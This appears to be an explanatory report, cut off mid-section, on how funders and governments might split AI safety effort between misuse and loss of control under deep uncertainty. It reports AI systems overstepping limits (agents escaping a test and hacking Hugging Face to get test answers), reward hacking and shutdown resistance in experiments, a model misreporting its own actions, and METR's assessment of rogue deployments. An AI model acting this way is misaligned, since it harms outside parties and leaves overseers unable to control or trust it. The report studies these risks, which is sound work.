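# Dividing AI Safety Effort Between Misuse and Loss of Control Under Deep Uncertainty

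## The decision and what makes its uncertainty deep

Much AI safety work tries to prevent one of two kinds of serious harm from artificial intelligence. Misuse is harm that people deliberately use an AI system to cause, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control, which some researchers call autonomy risk, is harm that arises because an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and people cannot reliably correct it. Funders, governments and AI companies have limited money, staff and political attention to divide between the two. The split is the share that each receives, and there are no agreed probabilities from which to calculate it.

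A foundation makes this split through its grants. The same million dollars can pay for software that checks orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, or for academics who study whether a model's stated reasons match its internal workings. Grants often run for years, so the foundation has to guess what will matter when the results come in.

A government institute has to divide its staff's time between misuse and loss of control. An evaluator who spends a month finding out whether a chatbot can guide a novice through growing a pathogen cannot spend that month testing whether an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) will switch off the software that monitors it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) advises regulators facing this choice neither to dismiss loss of control nor to take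 resources away from risks with stronger evidence behind them. This advice rules out the extremes but doesn't specify how much time each risk should get.

An AI company can use its researchers and computing power to train filters that block requests for help with weapons, or to run long tests of how its agents behave when they have a chance to escape oversight. Some work addresses both misuse and loss of control. Uuk and colleagues point out that a system's ability to persuade people, or to copy itself onto other machines, matters for both risks, so a test of either ability is useful for addressing both.

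Criminals misuse an AI model when they have it write a program that locks a hospital's files and then demand a ransom. In misuse like this, the model does what its user wants, which is to cause damage. An example of loss of control is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed one of the three investigators in *Ajeya Cotra* (2026).

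Loss of control has no settled definition, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warned when legislators were already writing the term into bills. The playbook distinguishes three degrees by how severe the consequences are and how hard it is to interrupt them. A "deviation" is mild and easy to stop, "bounded" loss of control is severe but still possible to stop, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. Researchers also separate active cases, in which a system works around human oversight, from passive ones, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer follow them. Human intention distinguishes misuse from loss of control. If someone deliberately builds an agent to evade shutdown, that is misuse, and if the builder then cannot recall it either, it is also loss of control.

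### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Roulette is a standard example of risk. The player does not know where the ball will land, but knows every slot, the chance of each and what each bet pays. Decision theorists write such a problem as a table with a row for each action, a column for each possible state of the world and a consequence in every cell. The orthodox rule, as Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes it, is to choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

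EU(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) · u(c(*a*, *s*))

Here p(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, c(*a*, *s*) is the consequence of taking action *a* in that state, and u is the value the decision-maker places on that consequence. The sum is over all states.

Under deep uncertainty some of these ingredients are missing or in dispute. The standard definition comes from three researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute. According to Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, uncertainty is deep where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

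1. the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces relate to one another (in the formula, roughly c);
2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters (p);
3. how to value the possible outcomes (u).

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight had drawn a simpler distinction between risk, which people can calculate, and uncertainty, which they cannot. His distinction concerns probabilities, while deep uncertainty also covers rival models and values, and can arise between people who have no doubts. A minister is deeply uncertain if she has to act on the joint advice of one adviser who is certain that a danger is negligible and another who is certain that it is likely, even though neither adviser is uncertain in Knight's sense.

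Not knowing a number is a much smaller problem than deep uncertainty. A company may not know how often its filter lets through a request for a nerve agent recipe, but it can try several thousand such requests and count how many get through. Everyone agrees on what the number means and how to get it, and the only question is whether the test is worth running.

More research does not always turn deep uncertainty into this kind of ignorance. In *Managing deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel traces it partly to inherent limits on predicting complex systems and partly to the way these systems change while people study them. Stakeholders' differing views of the problem add to it. Lempert and colleagues allow that evidence can narrow some disputes. Climate scientists might agree on a probability distribution for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and convince any reasonable party of it,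 but they could not do the same for the chance that a new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper. Questions about future AI systems look more like the question about that technology.

### Predict-then-act planning

Quantitative advice to governments and companies usually follows a pattern that the RAND paper *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls "predict-then-act". Analysts use the evidence to form a best estimate of the future, then recommend whatever does best if that estimate is right. An institute dividing its staff this way would settle on a probability and a scale of damage for misuse and for loss of control, estimate how much each additional evaluator would reduce each risk, and hire accordingly. The paper accepts this approach where predictions are accurate and uncontroversial, but argues that elsewhere it tends to end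 in deadlock or overconfidence.

Policy disputes deadlock when people argue about projections instead of plans. Everyone involved can see which assumptions favour which policy, so where the data allow a wide range of assumptions, Lempert and colleagues expect each side to pick the probabilities that suit it. Inside an AI institute, for example, the biosecurity team would have a reason to give a low estimate of the chance of losing control of AI, while the team that studies runaway agents would have a reason to give a high one, and both could do so without contradicting the evidence. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that under these conditions, advice built on predictions can make the public lose trust in experts.

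Overconfidence is harder to notice, because the analysis looks finished. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed a law under which the government would share very large losses. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. They had no way to represent what future Congresses would do for uninsured owners after a large attack, so they assumed that owners would get nothing. RAND's analysts varied that compensation from nothing to all of the loss, along with 16 other uncertain factors, and ran their model thousands of times. The law saved taxpayers money over most of the range, and the two agencies would have reached the opposite answer if they had assumed almost any level of compensation other than zero.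 This is RAND's account of its own study, but whoever tells it, the agencies' result depended on a single assumption that many people at the time thought unrealistic.

A foundation with one board avoids the deadlock, since it can adopt its own probabilities without having to persuade anyone. Lempert and colleagues concede that a single decision-maker may become confident in a particular set of estimates. But the board can still be wrong, and it is less likely to find out early because no other party is there to dispute its figures.

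### The forecasts of November 2026

How soon AI will be able to do AI research without people matters a great deal to the split, because the worst loss-of-control scenarios involve systems more capable than the people overseeing them. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply revised its views. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Seventeen days later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the update, and Ege Erdil,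 a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The thirteen-year gap between 2027 and 2040 somewhat overstates the disagreement, since full automation is a broader milestone than replacing AI researchers. Both men estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil says about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Other forecasts from the same month are similar. Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Patel interviewed in *Paul Christiano* (2026), sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

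Erdil traces the gap to a disagreement about how AI progress works, which makes it a dispute over models in the sense of the 2003 definition. The disagreement is about the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of outside data for AI research. This yields better systems, which find further efficiencies, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. Ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above half. A similar disagreement affects the forecasters' own models. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original model extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.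 They write that people "strongly disagree" about how far that length will grow faster than exponentially as computing power and algorithms improve, and that the answer can lead to "vastly different predictions".

Probabilities have also changed quickly within a single group. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, after only three months. In August the group's forecasts barely changed, and its members felt somewhat more confident in them. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.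 An institute that had used that model to fix its split in August would have been relying on a forecast that the model's own makers abandoned before winter. The new forecast may not last either. It relies most on METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive does not establish how likely we are to lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described expert opinion on that likelihood as "particularly contested" compared with other AI risks. Misuse is also uncertain, because attackers choose their methods in response to the defences they meet.

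The parties also disagree about values. One part of the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo concerns whether superintelligent systems would be more like descendants or invaders. This is partly a factual question about how such systems would treat people, but two people could agree on the answer and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to direct the future, even kindly. Whoever divides the budget has to weigh a cyberattack that shuts hospitals for a month against a slightly higher chance of an irreversible change. A minister who answers for the hospitals and a foundation that cares most about future generations might accept the same probabilities and choose very different splits. They might also disagree about whether it is worse to act too early or too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too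 early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Lead time, the time between deciding on an action and its taking effect, complicates how arrival dates should affect the split between misuse and loss of control. Early dates do not simply mean more money for loss of control, or late dates more for misuse. A research programme that needs six years to produce a method for controlling advanced AI is worth funding if Erdil's median is right and nearly worthless if the decisive systems arrive in 2027. In the 2027 case, the useful spending on loss of control is on measures that work within months, such as better monitoring. But a funder who waits for the dates to become clear may have too little time left for the slow work, as the 2025 safety report cautioned.

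Disagreement about probabilities affects some decisions more than others. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave different figures, one 20% and the other over 50%. By Patel's account, they agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a plan it does not have on either figure. But they disagreed about whether to pause AI development, which Erdil thinks it is too early to do.

### The origins of the methods

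Decision making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods, developed since the 1990s, for finding choices that hold up despite such disagreements. Helgeson names RAND and Deltares, a Dutch institute for water research, among the core contributors. At RAND, James Dewar and colleagues published assumption-based planning in 1993, a way of finding the weak points in an existing plan. In the same year Steven Bankes described exploratory modelling, in which analysts run a simulation under many assumptions to learn what follows from each. The 2003 book by Lempert, Popper and Bankes drew on both for what became robust decision making. Dutch water researchers, at Deltares and elsewhere, developed adaptive pathways, which are sequences of actions with the conditions for switching between them worked out in advance. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the methods all consider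 a wide range of plausible futures, look for policies that hold up across them (called robust policies) and provide for later adjustment. Orthodox decision theory starts from a finished table of actions, states and consequences, but Helgeson observes that much of the effort in these methods goes into deciding what belongs in the table. The analyst often begins with a plan already under discussion and searches for the futures in which it would fail.

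## How strong the evidence is for misuse and for loss of control

Analysts should test a split of effort in futures that fit what people already know about each risk. Many people summarize this knowledge by calling misuse "near-term" and loss of control "speculative". A harm can be both, because "near-term" describes when it may arrive and "speculative" describes the evidence for it. In June 1945, for example, nobody had ever set off an atomic bomb, and one destroyed Hiroshima two months later.

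The labels run together four questions about a harm:

- how soon it may come
- how strong the evidence for it is
- how large it could be
- whether people could undo it

The playbook by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguishes deviation from bounded and strict loss of control. It plots 12 scenarios from the literature on separate axes for severity and persistence. A deviation causes too little economic damage for US agencies to treat it as a national event, while strict loss of control includes human extinction. Stix and colleagues fear that without such distinctions, officials will raise false alarms over minor incidents and people will come to see loss of control as "remote, impalpable, and speculative".

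Misuse varies just as widely. Using a chatbot to write scam emails and using one to build a pathogen are both misuse, but the four questions have different answers in each case. Even a lot of evidence about the scams is little help in judging the risk from the pathogen.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Attackers already use AI to break into computer systems. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations of its usage policy between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of users it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Users also began to rely on AI at later stages of an attack. AI-assisted phishing, a common way of getting into a system, fell by 8.6%, while the use of AI to find valid accounts after getting in rose by 8.9%. Anthropic concludes that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk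 attackers, and that the difference now lies in how well they orchestrate the AI's work.

This evidence comes from real attackers, unlike most evidence on AI risk, but the sample includes only those Anthropic caught. If its investigators got better at spotting serious attackers during the year, the share of high-risk accounts would have risen even if the attackers had not changed. A count of banned accounts also cannot show how many attacks would have succeeded without AI.

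Security companies see attacks from the victims' side. One of them, CrowdStrike, follows more than 280 named groups of attackers and counted 89% more AI-enabled operations than a year earlier (Çıtak, 2026, *CrowdStrike*). The average time intruders took to spread beyond the first machine they entered fell to 29 minutes. Neither figure shows how much of the change is due to AI, and the percentage increase doesn't show how common AI-enabled operations are. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious.

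Sophos (2026), another security company, concludes more modestly that AI helps attackers get through familiar steps faster. In its own investigations and across a customer base of over 625,000 organisations, it found only limited evidence of entirely new types of attack. It expects that its industry undercounts AI use, because investigators can usually see what an attacker did but not whether a chatbot helped. In one unusual case Sophos could tell, because the attacker's development tools were still on a device its staff could examine. TechInformed, a technology news site, quotes a similar caveat from the telecoms company Verizon, whose 2025 report on data breaches relied on AI platforms' own accounts of how attackers use them.

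There is strong evidence that AI-assisted cyberattacks happen, but weak evidence of how much damage AI adds. AI's ability to help attackers has grown, however. Earlier in 2026, TechInformed reported that AI could not run reliable attacks from start to finish without people. In August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is weaker than finding that Astra had those capabilities, but OpenAI took the possibility seriously enough to expand its safety testing and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

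### Biological uplift

In biology, the usual measure is "uplift", which is how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out the methods and materials for themselves. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

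The main test was whether participants could complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

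The other results lean towards a small benefit from AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though even this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

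The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices often failed to get the models' best performance.

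The two findings are compatible if the hard part of the work is physical. A model can explain a procedure correctly to someone who then contaminates the cells. But Hong and colleagues found that the models also gave bad advice, often recommending the wrong genetic sequences and reagents. The trial tested only models from mid-2025, and better ones could avoid these mistakes. It also tested novices working alone, so it is poor evidence about trained biologists or organised groups. On the other hand, a real attacker using a commercial model would usually face the filters that the researchers had removed.

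More people doing advanced biology also means more accidents, which are neither misuse nor loss of control. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes laboratory accidents as more frequent than some forms of misuse but usually less severe. Some precautions reduce both accidents and misuse. For example, tracking dangerous materials makes them harder to steal or mishandle.

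### Nineteen studies of loss of control

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published what they call the first structured assessment of the quality of the experimental evidence for loss of control. From the literature on how people might lose control of AI, they identified eight properties that would contribute to it. They then collected 19 influential studies of those properties. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs to assess.

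Three of the researchers rated each pair separately, then settled differences by majority vote. They looked at three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity** is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A model that recognises a safety test may understand its own situation, or it may have seen the test in its training data.
- **Content validity** is whether the test covers the whole property. Winning an online debate is only a small part of persuasion.
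- **External validity** is whether the result would hold in real use.

For each kind, the researchers rated a study "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". If most of the ratings were "proceed with caution", the evidence counted as "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the study had found the property. Evidence needed at least two "reasonable" ratings to count as "highly" plausible or implausible. The researchers then combined the studies of each property into one verdict and checked how it would change if they had been stricter or more generous.

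| Property | Studies | Verdict | If stricter | If more generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without supervision) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
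| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores it) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
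| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs in order to reach a goal) | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Their overall verdict on loss of control is "weakly plausible". Only one study received a "highly" rating in either direction, and it was evidence against situational awareness. No study received a "reasonable" rating for external validity.

The work on reward hacking illustrates why the verdicts are weak. In one experiment, researchers trained models in a series of environments that were progressively easier to cheat in. Some of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their rewards, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training to make them harmless did not fully stop it. But they did so less than 1% of the time, and no ordinary company would train a model on such a curriculum. In another experiment, 16 models faced scenarios in which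 someone was about to shut them down. Many acted to prevent it, but the scenarios left harmful action as the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, so the models may only have been solving the problem they were given. Uuk and colleagues repeat a warning from other researchers that work on AI scheming could repeat the mistake of the 1970s ape-language studies, which read too much human-like strategy into what their subjects did.

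"Weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence, not a low probability. A likely event can have weak evidence behind it if nobody has studied it properly. Uuk and colleagues also declined to combine the eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control itself. The properties may all be necessary for it, but nobody knows whether they would be enough together or how they affect one another.

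The verdict is also out of date, because the search for studies ended in August 2025 and the models in them came out no later than the middle of that year. Uuk and colleagues regard their assessment as a baseline for monitoring, and note that several of the properties are becoming stronger as models improve. The laboratory trial of biological uplift also used models from the summer of 2025, so the age of the models is no reason to trust the evidence on biological misuse more. Uuk and colleagues' assessment covers only AI systems that actively seek power against their developers' wishes, and leaves out the gradual handover of decisions to AI.

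Better studies may not settle the matter, because the most convincing ones would be too dangerous to run. To show under real conditions that a model can spread across the internet and survive attempts to remove it, researchers would have to let one try. They can test the component skills in a closed environment, but critics can fairly object that the test was artificial. Researchers can't rely on waiting for accidents either, since people might not detect the worst ones or recover from them. Uuk and colleagues therefore ask regulators to adjust how much evidence they expect for different kinds of risk.

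If we should expect weak evidence whether or not the danger is real, then weak evidence cannot count for much in either direction, and someone could use this argument to justify fears of almost any catastrophe. Uuk and colleagues partly meet this objection by asking for more evidence, such as realistic tests and incident reports, instead of assuming the worst. Their assessment may also be biased, because all three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and because studies with striking results were more likely to be influential enough for them to include. Both biases would tend to make the evidence look stronger, but the raters still judged it weak.

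### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had loosened their safeguards to do so, and the agents were after the hidden answers to the test. Experts disagree about whether this was loss of control. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, who says that the system had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at its task. On this reading, the remedy is better engineering. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, told Stokel-Walker that the testing was normal but that OpenAI should probably have isolated its test environment from the outside world.

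Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, agrees that nothing suggests a malicious goal. He still calls the behaviour rogue, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. How long it went unnoticed also supports treating the incident as a warning. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and that OpenAI did not realise its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI's own response includes both readings. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company said it needed to strengthen its models' alignment (how far they pursue what their developers intend) as well as its protections and monitoring. A spokesperson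 quoted by Fortune (2026) called the incident "an important moment for AI safety".

The two readings agree on most of the facts but differ over whether loss of control requires an AI system to have turned against people. The main theory of loss of control does not require that. According to the theory, a system that pursues almost any goal hard enough will tend to gather resources and get around obstacles, because doing so helps it reach the goal. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test fits that description fairly well. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems will resist correction or try to hold on to power, which would make loss of control permanent.

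Whether the incident counts as loss of control also depends on the definition. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and for about a week OpenAI could do neither. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude this incident. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it looks like a deviation. Hugging Face initially reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and found no sign of changes to its public models. The Decoder later reported compromised credentials on four other platforms. Still, the incident provides a kind of evidence that the 19 studies could not, because the victim was a real company and nobody had set up the break-in as an experiment.

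There were other such cases that summer. A day before OpenAI took responsibility, it said it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured a test. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, also lists Anthropic among the companies with recent incidents.

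### Evidence from inside the companies

A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The researchers concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. They expected this to change substantially within months.

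METR's researchers saw far more than outsiders usually do, but they depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it did not consider central and could not defend solidly. The reported risk is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though METR stands by its conclusions.

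In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

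A company gives up money and prestige when it shelves its newest model, so the decision is better evidence than a warning that requires no sacrifice. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is a problem for anyone trying to keep control of it. But the agent did this in tests, and OpenAI caught it before release. The case is evidence that alignment can fail in a leading model and that developers can still detect the failure.

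### What remains speculative

The four questions have different answers for the milder and the more extreme forms of each risk:

| Harm | How soon? | How strong is the evidence? | How large? | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Happening now | Strong that they happen, weak on how much damage AI adds | From single victims to essential services | Often, at a cost, but they cannot take back stolen data |
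| A biological attack with AI's help | Unknown | Large uplift on computer tasks, no significant effect on completing the laboratory work | Possibly catastrophic | They might contain an outbreak, but not bring back the dead |
| Agents that break out of tests or exceed their instructions | Happening now | Several documented cases in 2026 | Limited so far | So far, mostly |
| Irreversible, large-scale loss of control | Disputed | Theory, plus weak experimental evidence on its components | Up to human extinction | No |

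Irreversible, large-scale loss of control remains speculative. Nobody has seen it happen, and the argument that it could happen depends on systems more capable than those in the published experiments. But AI agents already sometimes take actions their developers would have forbidden, and these actions can harm outsiders before the developers notice.

The evidence for a catastrophic biological attack with AI's help also depends on extrapolation, from computer exercises and from a trial in which nine of 153 people completed the core tasks. A funder who wants to back only well-documented problems therefore has no reason to prefer misuse as a whole. Such a funder would support defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks (misuse) and containing and monitoring agents (mostly loss of control), but would spend little on preventing a biological catastrophe or a catastrophic loss of control. The case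 for spending on those depends on how bad and how permanent they would be, and on how quickly AI improves, about which existing experiments reveal very little.

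## Where safety effort goes now and the arguments over the split

Funders are increasing their spending without waiting for better evidence. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* attributes the urgency partly to forecasts that powerful AI may arrive within a few years. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years.

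### Recent grants and programmes

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI do what people intend. The project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By the time of the first grants it had £27 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. One funded team, at Stanford, is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Another, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is applying the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems.

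Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, announced in July 2026, gives $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments. The grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Of the $160 million, $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

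The British government's latest money leans towards misuse. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, lists four security programmes:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures
- an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute
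- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of essential services
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" run partly by AI agents

The laboratory will begin by working to detect new biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million between them. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will contribute computing credits, model access and technical support instead of cash, and that the government has not said over what period it will spend its own £100 million. OpenAI has also made a much larger commitment to cybersecurity, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026)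 describes as a mixture of AI tools, training and technical help for essential services.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is funding work on both risks. By June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The programme covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, but the foundation did not announce how much each area would get.

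### Why these amounts do not add up to a ratio

These sums don't divide neatly between misuse and loss of control. Counting Coefficient's 2025 AI safety grants as loss of control and its biosecurity grants as misuse would give loss of control more than five times as much, but the AI safety money also pays for work on misuse. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants, lists "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment" as a single research area. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, which is how many people would misuse it, while unintentional misalignment belongs to loss of control. Coefficient's biosecurity grants are not solely about AI misuse either, since better defences against pandemics also help against natural ones.

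Other funders use different categories. The British laboratory is meant to help with a wide range of biological risks, only some of which involve AI. The OpenAI Foundation's work on young people mostly concerns neither misuse nor loss of control as defined here.

The amounts also measure different things. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A third of Resolution's grant is conditional. A company that donates £100 million in credits may spend much less providing them. Adding up press releases would also count some money twice, because the $7.5 million grant that OpenAI announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* is the same money as its £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project.

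The largest gap in the spending data is what AI companies spend on safety for their own models, which they don't disclose. OpenAI writes that it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research. If the companies together spend more than the foundations, as they easily could, most of the published grant money might go to one risk while most of the field's total spending goes to the other.

Money, staff and political attention are also separate budgets. Coefficient says it is limited mainly by staff time. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to reach projects for lack of people to direct it, though 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, gets most of its funding from Coefficient and was recruiting for such jobs. The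 shortage may get worse if more money arrives, and the scarce resource to divide would then be the attention of a few dozen grantmakers. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public.

Political attention and funding can go to different risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* attributes the pressure on governments in the autumn of 2026 to security incidents during the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those incidents were closer to loss of control than to misuse. Yet £295 million of the £415 million in the Treasury's four security programmes is for biosecurity and cyber defence, and the rest goes to the AI Security Institute, which works on both risks.

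### The case for putting misuse first

People who want to put misuse first can argue from three premises:

1. The harm is well established. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and everyone remembers a pandemic.
2. Defenders know what to do about it and can see whether they have done it.
3. A limited budget does the most good where both the problem and the remedy are known.

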